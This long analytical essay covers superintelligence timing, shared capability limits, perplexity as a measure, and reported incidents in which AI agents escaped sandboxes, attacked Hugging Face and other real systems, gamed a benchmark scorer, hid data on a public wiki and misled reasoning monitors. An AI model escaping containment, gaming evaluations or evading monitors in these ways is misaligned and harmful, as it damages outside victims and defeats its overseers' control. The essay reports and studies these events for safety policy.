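The figures are reasonable given his assumptions. Bostrom gets 40 by subtracting the median age, a little over 30, from global life expectancy at birth, about 73, and rounding. This is slightly too low, because people who have already reached 30 will on average live past 73. Using 45 instead would only reduce the break-even risk to 96.8%. The 1,400 comes from the death rate of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, about 0.07% a year. Someone who faced that rate forever would live roughly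 1,400 more years on average (1/0.0007).

The break-even risk depends heavily on the size of the benefit. If superintelligence gave people only 20 extra years, for a total of 60, the break-even risk would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

Discounting, which gives less weight to benefits the later they arrive, also reduces the break-even risk. At 3% a year, a year of life a century from now counts for about a twentieth as much as a year now. With a constant death rate m and a discount rate r, a person's remaining life is worth 1/(m + r) years. That gives 1/(0.025 + 0.03), or 18.2 years, without superintelligence and 1/(0.0007 + 0.03), or 32.6 years, with it. The break-even risk falls to 1 − 18.2/32.6, or about 44%. Bostrom doesn't state this figure, but it fits his results. In his model, with no prospect of safety progress, it is best to launch when the risk is 20% and never to launch when it is 50%.

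Waiting becomes more attractive if safety research reduces the risk. Suppose the risk falls by a tenth each year. In Bostrom's model 2.5% of people die during each year of waiting. At a risk of 50%, a year of research removes 5 percentage points, which is worth the deaths. At about 19%, it removes only about 2 points, and further waiting costs more than it gains. Getting from 50% to 19% takes 9.4 years. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the best delay for many such combinations:

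| Risk at the start | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year | Risk falls 10% a year, with 3% discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 6.8 months | None |
| 20% | None | 8.1 months | 2.6 years | 2.6 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 11.3 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 15.8 years |

Bostrom's table appears to contain a misprint. For a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year, it lists 14.3 years, but his formula gives 31.4.

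His model also overstates how many people would die during a short delay. It gives everyone the same 2.5% chance of dying each year, whereas most people die when they are old. That rate would mean about 200 million deaths a year, but the actual number is about 62 million, or 170,000 a day. The best delays would therefore be longer than those in the table.

Counting future generations changes the result even more. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom counted everyone who might ever live and calculated that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. To see why the result changes so much, suppose the only downside of waiting is a 0.1% chance each year that something else wipes out humanity, and that safety research still reduces the risk from AI by a tenth each year. Humanity then has the best chance of surviving if it waits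 until the risk from AI is just under 1%. If the risk starts at 50%, that takes about 38 years instead of 9.

Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, attacks Bostrom for leaving these people out of the new paper. He thinks most people would turn down a life of 1,000 years if it came with even a small risk of extinction. He also thinks a company should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before it builds a superintelligence. Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss consent.

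Bostrom responded to similar criticism in the online discussion of his paper, saying he would not argue that the paper's standpoint is correct. He regards it as one possible part of a more complicated view. That is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it also means nobody should cite the 97% as a sufficient reason to build.

### Fast development, then a pause

Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He would move quickly until AGI exists and then, if necessary, pause before deploying it widely. He expects safety research to be most productive just after AGI is built, because researchers could then study the real system under controlled conditions and use its abilities to help them. If the year of waiting came earlier, as many people would die during it, but researchers would probably learn less.

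In one scenario, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months after AGI exists, 25% a year for the next year and 5% a year for five years after that. If the risk starts at 50%, the best pause is 1.3 years. By then the risk would be about 26%, and in the model further progress is too slow to justify waiting longer. Bostrom therefore recommends a period of closed development that would end when the expected benefits of release outweighed the danger, which may be long before anyone could call the system safe.

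He worries more about pauses that come too early or that governments impose. An early pause might seem pointless and make people less willing to accept a later one. A ban might drive the work into secret or military projects, or become permanent. Rules that allowed development only after a system met certain standards might be better in theory, but he thinks the standards could be hard to specify precisely enough, a difficulty the Statement shares.

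Yudkowsky and Soares would not accept that the late pause is safe. In Bostrom's model, AI can cause a catastrophe only when someone launches it, so researchers can study it beforehand without danger. If a superintelligence could escape or manipulate its developers, the danger would begin much earlier. Bostrom suggests increasing the system's capabilities slowly while researchers look for faults. That could work if, at some stage, the system is similar enough to a superintelligence for researchers to learn what they need to know but still too weak to defeat them. Yudkowsky's argument about testing implies that there is no such stage.

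The model also assumes that test results reflect, if imprecisely, how dangerous a system is. A system with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe fails each test 20% of the time, and one with a 95% chance nearly always fails. But a dangerous system that recognised the tests might pass them all, so researchers could become more confident during the pause without making the system any safer.

A company may not be able to pause for long enough on its own. As in his 2017 paper on openness, Bostrom likes the idea of a leading developer using its lead to work on safety. Such a pause requires no new regulator and ends when a rival catches up. But he put the leader's advantage in early 2026 at a few months, and his scenario called for a pause of 1.3 years. The leader's rivals would probably have to stop too for a pause to last that long.

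## The case for going on under limits shared by all developers

If every leading developer stopped at the same point, none would fall behind by being careful, and a pause could last longer than any one company's lead over its nearest rival. In the second half of 2026, senior people at OpenAI and Anthropic argued publicly for such an arrangement. They want to keep building more capable systems, but to cross each capability threshold only after stated safeguards exist, under rules that also bind their rivals.

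Unlike the Future of Life Institute's Statement, this position allows development to continue until it reaches a limit. It also covers more than a release policy, because a limit on what a company may build applies even to models the company never releases.

### From the July appeal to the November essay

The proposal developed over several months. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, lists a July appeal by 1,134 staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and other laboratories among the proposal's forerunners. In September Sam Altman told the UN Security Council that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI.

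The same month, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for stronger safeguards and international coordination. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) recalls a night in mid-2023 when early results convinced him that OpenAI could train models to reason at scale. He and a colleague stayed at the office, trying to take in that they would live to see machines meaningfully smarter than themselves and wondering how to alert people.

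OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from 21 September, sets out a US-led plan for complementary national and international standards, with common measurements and rules for reporting incidents. It also lists building an automated AI researcher among the company's main goals. OpenAI was therefore asking for a way to control the pace of AI while working on the invention most likely to speed it up. The company's answer is that the automated researcher would help with alignment and that people would stay part of the process.

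On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published the fullest version of the proposal, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They would rather give up superintelligence than let people lose control of the future, and they think every frontier laboratory should be willing to make the same commitment. They propose two principles. The first, as quoted in Downes's (2026) commentary of the same title, is that "there should be evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". The second is that developers should have to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold.

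The second principle would extend something like OpenAI's existing Preparedness Framework to all developers. The first is more unusual because it would restrict even a system that did exactly what its developers wanted. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes the reason: "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". Ilya Sutskever had wanted a similar cap. If Altman and Brockman are right, Safe Superintelligence could solve alignment completely and its system could still be too capable to switch on.

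The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and as human abilities grow. The second condition could be circular if human abilities include what people can do with AI. People who use AI can do more each year, so each new model would help to justify a more capable successor. Altman and Brockman leave it to society to decide how far a superintelligence should exceed human intelligence.

Altman and Brockman argue that the rules should apply to all developers because a cautious company would otherwise fall behind. OpenAI had some experience of this when it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost". But they also value competition, which they credit with driving progress, giving people choice and preventing a concentration of power. They would let developers keep competing but limit how far any of them may advance before the safeguards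 catch up.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

Developers can't share a limit unless they agree on what to measure. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. In his view, most AI techniques harness an intelligence that comes from the one simple process of training a network to predict a very large body of data. Predicting data is mathematically equivalent to compressing it, because anyone who can predict a text well can store it in less space by giving short codes to likely continuations. OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ".

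A model reads text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Before each token it assigns a probability to everything that might come next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to turn these probabilities into a score. The tester looks up p, the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, and takes the negative of its natural logarithm. The average over the whole text is the log-perplexity, which researchers also call the pretraining loss:

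log-perplexity = average of −ln p

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

Suppose a model gave the next three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, which average 0.77, and the perplexity is e^0.77, or about 2.2. The model was about as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 2.2 equally likely options. A perfect predictor would have a log-perplexity of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

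Pachocki published log-perplexities for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. The table takes the main figures from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and adds the conversion.

| Stage | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 |
| A model that started producing groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 2.14 |
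| The next window, where Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 |

Small differences in these scores compound over a passage, because the probability a model assigns to 100 tokens in a row is the product of 100 separate probabilities. At these average scores, the model at 0.76 would assign the passage a probability about three million (e^15) times as high as GPT-4 would.

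Progress has also sped up. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for the evaluation group METR, fits two straight lines to OpenAI's scores. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast. A drop from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one. Pachocki thinks a similar burst of advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027.

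The new rate is based on a few models and less than a year of data. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. The blogger thezvi (2026) doubts this in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, but notes that OpenAI admits it used only a small amount of test text.

Under Pachocki's proposal, all developers would adopt the same limits, based on loss and other measurements. Each would promise not to cross a limit until it had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Altman and Brockman want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

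The main advantage of loss as a yardstick for closed development is that a company can measure it as soon as pretraining ends, before reinforcement learning has taught the model to act and before any employee has given it work. A limit on loss could therefore take effect while the model still only predicts text. Tests of the finished model's abilities come later, when some of the danger may already exist.

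Loss may also be a better guide than computing power, though outsiders can estimate computing power more easily. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in December that training most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations each, and often far fewer, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A developer that finds more efficient methods can make a much stronger model without using more chips. A limit on chips would not account for that improvement, but it would show up in the loss if it came in pretraining.

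### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's loss curve. He accepts that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He also thinks developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. But he sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss.

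The most serious problem is that loss does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning, which has produced much of the recent progress. The figures below come from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's post. The index is Anthropic's own score for overall capability, and higher is better.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
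| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train its reasoning models, o1 and o3, to work through a problem before answering. They have almost the same loss as GPT-4o but far higher capability. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly identical losses, while their capability index rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

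OpenAI's chart supports Kaplan's point. thezvi observes that the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Anyone who judged progress by loss during those years would have concluded that AI had nearly stopped improving. Loss has since become more informative because pretraining is improving quickly again, but the next advance may not come from pretraining.

Kaplan also objects that a company could cheat. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), he argues that changes to training can make the loss worse without weakening the model, at almost no cost. A company near the limit could then easily stay within it.

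A limit on pretraining might also make development more dangerous, because companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, where Kaplan sees a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has thousands of training environments, the artificial tasks on which its models practise, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. OpenAI has reason to take this concern seriously, because it ranked its own largest reinforcement learning runs among its riskiest work.

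*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) overstates the disagreement between Kaplan and OpenAI when it says Kaplan thinks OpenAI's proposed brake "would not work". Pachocki asked for limits based on loss and other measurements. Kaplan wants to keep loss and also track a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic intends to share data on these with OpenAI and others.

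Kaplan's additions are closer to what people fear, but harder to measure. A model that can evade monitoring might do so during the test. Only the company can see how much faster its research has become, and even it may not know what the pace would have been without AI. Loss has the advantage that it can be measured on a raw model, before the training that might teach the model to please or deceive a tester.

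Kaplan thinks these measures would fit with a proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for the period after a new model finishes training. Amodei wrote the essay "We must pace the frontier", which Pachocki's post links to when it mentions the urgency of shared safety measures. The two companies therefore agree on more than their argument about loss suggests. Both want to control the pace of development, and both have now published data that laboratories normally keep from their rivals.

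The data also confirm that both companies have stronger models than the ones they sell. OpenAI's chart includes an unreleased model from November. Anthropic's includes three, from August, September and November. 机器之心 reports that the November model scores well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model.

### Why the companies' scores don't match

Even if everyone accepted loss as a measure, a loss of 0.76 would mean different things at different companies. OpenAI tests its models on code from its private codebase, Anthropic tests on its own code, and some code is easier to predict. Outsiders can therefore compare how fast the two companies' losses fall, but not how low they are.

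Companies also divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, so that the negative logarithms add up to 200 for each. If one model divides the passage into 250 tokens, its log-perplexity is 0.8. If the other divides it into 200, its log-perplexity is 1.0, although it is just as good. Some readers of OpenAI's chart suspect it has this problem, because GPT-4o divides text differently from GPT-4.

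Testers could solve the token problem by dividing the total by the number of characters instead of tokens. The use of different texts is harder to fix. If the developers published a common test, a model might train on it and score well by memorising the answers. A neutral organisation could keep the text secret and test everyone's models, but each company would have to give it access to a raw model that might be one of its most valuable secrets. For a start, thezvi would settle for comparing each company's models with its earlier ones. That would show whether a company was speeding up, but it wouldn't give rivals a common limit.

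Even if developers agreed on a score, they would still need to know which abilities to expect at each value. Eliezer Yudkowsky, responding to OpenAI's chart, wrote that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the scale. OpenAI had to have a model at 0.76 before it learned that such a model could do groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects something transformative between 0.68 and 0.70, but he can't tell from the score whether that will be a cure for a disease or a way to escape monitoring. A limit is most useful if developers set it before they reach the dangerous ability, and at present they would have to guess the score at which that ability will appear.

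This is a reason to set the first limit cautiously and tie it to something people can check, such as whether monitors still catch planted misbehaviour. It is also a reason to expect arguments, since every developer that hasn't yet reached the limit can truthfully say that nobody has shown it to be the right one.

### What governments have agreed to

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that the two-page accord asks of companies that train and deploy frontier models:

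- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment;
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether the company fixes the faults it finds;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls;
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the rest and receives their reports.

The accord has less to do with superintelligence than its title suggests. On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", so the term covers models already on sale. The accord applies to training as well as deployment, so it covers unreleased systems. But all four layers concern whether a company's controls work, and none sets a level of capability at which the company must stop.

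The accord is also voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, although it says the government might eventually turn the measures into law. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Washington was considering whether to give it legal force.

The accord's most useful provision for a shared limit may be the companies' promise to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. Altman has said that discussing perplexity could further this work. The meetings would give the companies a place to negotiate a limit, and the outside auditors could in principle check that each company respects it.

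However, the signatories are all American. If they alone stopped at a limit, they could wait only until the best developer outside the group caught up. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor estimate that open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. An agreement among the six would let each company rely on the whole group's lead over outsiders, which is longer than its own lead but still limited. Altman's appeal to the Security Council makes sense because only governments could bring in developers who don't want to join.

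### Whether rivals would keep to a limit

Altman and Brockman's essay leaves out most of what would make a limit enforceable. Constantin points out that they do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that laboratories respect it, or what would happen to those that did not. Downes calls the essay a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

That is too harsh for a document presented as a starting point. OpenAI also gave something up by publishing its scores, which Pachocki acknowledges give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands. But Downes is right that the proposal doesn't currently forbid any company to do anything, so a developer could endorse both principles and carry on as before.

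A simple model shows why the missing parts matter. Suppose a company rates the possible outcomes from 0 to 10. It gives 10 to everyone respecting the limit, 8 to crossing it alone, 3 to crossing it when at least one rival does too, and 0 to holding back while a rival crosses. If q is the probability that all its rivals hold back, the company does better by respecting the limit when

10q > 8q + 3(1 − q), or q > 0.6.

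This company sincerely prefers that everyone hold back, and it will hold back if it is at least 60% sure that all the others will. If it has five rivals who decide independently, being 90% sure of each is not enough, because the chance that all five hold back is 0.9^5, or about 59%. The company would then cross the limit, even though everyone might have preferred that nobody did.

Outside checks could change the result even without a penalty. If they made the company 95% sure that each rival would hold back, the chance that all five would do so would rise to 77%. A penalty would help even more. If the company lost 2 points for crossing the limit, it would need to be only 20% sure that the others would hold back.

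The ratings are invented, and those of real companies may be less favorable to restraint. A company that expected to win the whole market by crossing alone might rate that outcome at 12, higher than it rates everyone holding back. No amount of trust would then restrain it, and only a penalty could. Altman and Brockman have declared that they would rather never build a superintelligence than lose control of it, which suggests that they don't rate the outcomes this way. Their investors may see things differently, and their rivals can't know whether the two would keep to the declaration if they had a real chance to pull ahead.

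The best argument for trying a voluntary limit anyway is that it could be in place much sooner than a treaty. If loss keeps falling at the 2026 rate, the models that Pachocki expects to be transformative are months away. If companies had already agreed on a measurement and got used to reporting it, legislators would also have something definite to write into law. But a voluntary promise could make a law seem unnecessary, especially to a government that already wants the industry to police itself.

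A shared limit would be hardest to enforce on a developer that works in secret. When a company sells its models, rivals can test them and notice a sudden jump in ability. Safe Superintelligence has no customers and is not among the accord's signatories. It could cross any limit on capability without outsiders noticing, and so could OpenAI or Anthropic with a model kept for internal research.

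## Does keeping a system unreleased protect people outside?

A model that a company uses only for internal research can still harm people outside the company. In July 2026, a model that OpenAI had never intended to release attacked another company, Hugging Face. Two research groups had warned of this danger a year earlier.

METR argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) that a powerful AI system can endanger the public while its developer is still training it or using it privately. Developers mostly tested models shortly before release, much as carmakers crash-test cars and drug companies run clinical trials. METR accepted that such tests prevent many harms, but thought they suited products that mainly endanger their users. It compared powerful AI to dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, which need strict security from the start.

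METR described three ways a system could cause harm before release: it might pursue goals nobody intended, thieves might steal its weights, or employees might misuse it. A test shortly before release comes too late to prevent any of these if the company has already used the model internally for months. METR therefore wanted companies to forecast a model's abilities before training it and test for dangerous ones before staff used it widely.

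Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) adds that the AI research community sees and understands internally used systems less than any others. Apollo itself had little information about how companies use them, which supports its point. Kwon and Casper observe that when a released product misbehaves, the public criticizes it and the company often responds by improving it. There is no such criticism when a model misbehaves in private, unless its effects reach someone outside.

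### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and data that developers share. In early July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, the hacking benchmark it later used to test Astra. Each agent had its own task, and none was allowed to use the internet or contact the others.

About 1,200 agents began exchanging messages, and roughly 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The figures are approximate because three investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and had to rely on AI agents to read most of the records. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the attack to an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol, which OpenAI sells, played a smaller part.

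The damage was serious but limited. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products.

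The agents were trying to cheat on the test. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the attack. Of the tasks the agents discussed with one another, 93% were among these 198. Most of the agents already had an answer they could submit, but they expected the automated scorer to check how they had obtained it. They attacked Hugging Face largely to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

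Some agents refused to take part. One called the activity "clearly unethical" in its written reasoning, and a few acted to stop others from transferring private data. Their refusals didn't prevent the attack, because enough other agents carried on. When a model runs in thousands of copies, good behaviour by most of them may not be enough to prevent harm.

OpenAI had an early warning in late May, when one of its teams noticed that agents were leaving messages and reaching the internet during training. But the people who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant this was, and testing resumed within days. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its systems and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, and the company connected its agents to the attack a day later.

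In its first account, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) called the incident unprecedented. It deactivated and encrypted the research model, and accepted slower research in exchange for stricter controls.

### What Anthropic found in its own records

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations. In August the company found a fourth, which its first search had missed.

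All four happened during hacking exercises that an outside partner had built. Claude's instructions described each exercise as a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. So, unlike OpenAI's agents, the models did not have to break through a barrier to get online.

| Claude model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
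|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems in January | Anthropic has not yet studied this case in depth |
| Opus 4.7 | Took credentials and user data from a company and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
| Mythos 5 | Published harmful software that 15 real systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Kept concluding that it was in a simulation |
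| Internal research model | Broke into one company's application after scanning about 9,000 targets | Stopped once it concluded that the target was real |

Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the day it found the first signs, and later informed the victims. The two it managed to reach before publishing its first report had not noticed anything. The January incident went undiscovered for about seven months. A broader search of roughly 481 million records found no other case as severe.

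In July Anthropic thought these incidents were closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because the models had good reason to think that everything was simulated. It changed its mind after rerunning Mythos 5 from points in the original record with clearer evidence that the systems were real. The clearer evidence made little difference, and only unambiguous evidence stopped the model. Anthropic now attributes the attacks partly to recklessness and partly to biased reasoning, meaning that the models interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue. The research model's decision to stop may have been luck, since it carried on in most reruns.

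Newer models do better, but they still need to be isolated. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

Monitoring is only a partial safeguard. Anthropic's new live monitors reliably catch this behaviour and can block it. But its new monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the model's reasoning that nothing was real misled them too.

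*Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Live-System Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since added real-time monitoring, stronger sandboxes and stricter controls on training. The problem is not limited to one company, since Meta also disclosed after the Hugging Face attack that its models had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios.

### Astra and the "Critical" rule

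On 7 August, while still dealing with the July attack, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in Astra, which had played no part in the attack. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards for a Critical model during development, whether or not the company plans to release it.

OpenAI's framework concerns severe harm, meaning death or serious injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model at the High level significantly increases existing risks of such harm, while a Critical model could cause it in a way that has no ready precedent. OpenAI must therefore halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard.

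The rule makes particular sense for hacking, because a model that can escape its sandbox or disable its monitors could make it harder for the company to detect every other danger, including those unrelated to computers.

OpenAI stopped only the activities on Astra that fell short of its new security controls, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). This seems compatible with the rule, which requires a complete halt only until the company has specified adequate safeguards. But OpenAI's leadership decides what is adequate, after advice from an internal safety group, so the rule does not guarantee a long halt.

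A bigger weakness is that the strictest requirements apply only to models rated Critical. OpenAI had rated Sol High, and Sol took part in the July attack. A company can therefore follow the Critical rule and still harm outsiders with a lower-rated model. OpenAI seems to have reached the same conclusion. In August it extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and tests in which models at Sol's level or above use tools, and said it needed an approach beyond the current framework.

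These measures took a lot of time, computing power and staff. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks and held back its largest planned run for longer. Monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covered, though the increase varied greatly between tasks. OpenAI also moved staff from other work to security, safety and alignment. A wealthy company can afford this, but its rivals may not take on the same expense and delay.

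### September

The new controls that OpenAI announced on 18 August failed within five weeks. On 20 September an agent that OpenAI was testing on an information search reached the internet without permission and sent questions to a public chatbot. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) notes that this was the first such breach the company had reported since the announcement. OpenAI acknowledged a gap in its network restrictions.

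The breach did little known harm, since a chatbot is there to answer questions and OpenAI has not reported any damage by the agent. The incident matters because the agent escaped an environment that the company had just spent weeks strengthening, when it had strong reason to be careful. Transluce, an independent research company, also found evidence that an OpenAI agent might have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange that weekend. OpenAI had not responded to that finding when Kahn wrote.

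OpenAI announced on 25 September that it had paused training of its most capable models, and it also stopped running them internally. OpenAI expects to need further pauses as AI develops, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). Three days after the announcement, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

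It also emerged that OpenAI agents searching US government websites earlier in the summer had gone beyond their instructions. In one case, they posted freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere on the internet. The commission said the agents had obtained nothing confidential. Kahn counts dozens more incidents, including some in which agents leaked ChatGPT users' private images.

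eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* describes how agents posted messages and preserved information on a small, public German wiki. When the administrator began deleting their pages in alphabetical order, one agent made a backup page whose name began with "ZZZ" so that it would last longer. The administrator had to clean up after the company's experiments without having agreed to take part in them.

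On 23 October OpenAI announced that it had resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models. It now bars internet access during frontier training, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the company also had its strongest models attack the new defences, and that the models found further ways to escape, reach the internet and communicate between tasks that should have been separate. Finding these weaknesses in a deliberate test is much better than learning of them from another victim, but it also suggests that OpenAI's engineers had missed some.

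### Theft of the weights

A model kept in a sandbox can still get out if someone steals its weights. It would then in effect be open-weight, but only for the thief, such as a criminal group or a foreign state.

METR points out that the risk of theft is harder to reverse than the risks of releasing a model or using it internally. A company can end those risks by withdrawing the model from customers or no longer using it, but somebody can still steal the weights for as long as they exist. Keeping a dangerous system unreleased for years while researchers work on its safety therefore gives thieves years to try to steal it.

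RAND, an American research organisation, published five security levels for model weights in 2024. Level 1 can keep out amateurs, and level 2 can stop opportunistic attempts by professional hackers. Level 3 can stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Level 4 can stop ordinary operations by the most capable states, and level 5 can stop those states' top-priority operations.

A superintelligence would surely be a top-priority target, so closed development would need level 5 security. RAND judged in 2024 that this level was not yet achievable and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic adopted a stricter security standard in May 2025, but it was not designed to stop a state programme that specifically targeted the company.

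The July incident provides some more recent evidence. Agents that were mainly trying to raise a test score obtained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters about six days after they turned to the company's network. They started inside the network, an advantage a foreign intelligence service would not have. But an intelligence service could recruit an employee, and it would try to avoid notice.

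OpenAI has since tightened access to its weights and encrypted saved copies of Astra. But a computer has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so an attacker with enough control of that computer may still be able to steal them.

Secrecy offers some protection, as METR concedes, because thieves are less likely to look for a model they have not heard of. This helps a company with an unannounced model more than one like SSI, which has announced that it is building a superintelligence.

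### Misuse by insiders

A company has far fewer employees than customers, but some employees can use versions of a model that refuse no requests. METR warns that they might misuse such a model for ideological or practical reasons, and that most people would not want a few individuals to decide in secret how to use it. No person directed the attacks of 2026, so those attacks provide no evidence about how likely employees are to misuse a model.

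In December, OpenAI and Anthropic announced weaknesses in cryptography. An employee who used an unreleased model to find such a weakness could sell it before anyone outside the company knew the model existed. With a superintelligence, a small group might even be able to seize power.

Secrecy would also leave everyone else unprepared. METR gives the example of a private image generator that can produce a convincing photograph of any scene. People who don't know it exists have less reason to be suspicious of photographs, so they may believe a forgery. A company that keeps its model private to prevent misuse can therefore make misuse by its own staff more effective.

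### Two readings of the record

Keeping a model private protects outsiders from people who would use it to attack them. If OpenAI had released July's research model without safeguards, anyone, including criminals, could have directed hundreds of its agents at a hospital or a bank.

A supporter of closed development can also argue that the process worked. Both companies were testing how well their models could hack, with many of the usual protections switched off. They found serious faults while the models were still too weak to do lasting damage, and fixed some of those faults. OpenAI also stopped valuable work twice in three months.

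Several of the faults also have known remedies. OpenAI found that the instructions and software around the customer version of a model can make it more than 100 times less likely to attack the infrastructure around an ExploitGym task. It also calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is encouraging but a little optimistic, because OpenAI built the monitoring after studying the attack closely, and future models may misbehave in ways nobody has studied.

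The less favourable reading is that isolation already fails with systems much weaker than a superintelligence. OpenAI learned of the agents' first unauthorised messages weeks before the attack and did not act on them effectively. Anthropic discovered its incidents only because a rival's disclosure prompted it to check, so other incidents may have gone unnoticed. OpenAI's improved environment later failed too. A more capable model would be better at finding weaknesses, and perhaps at hiding that it had found one.

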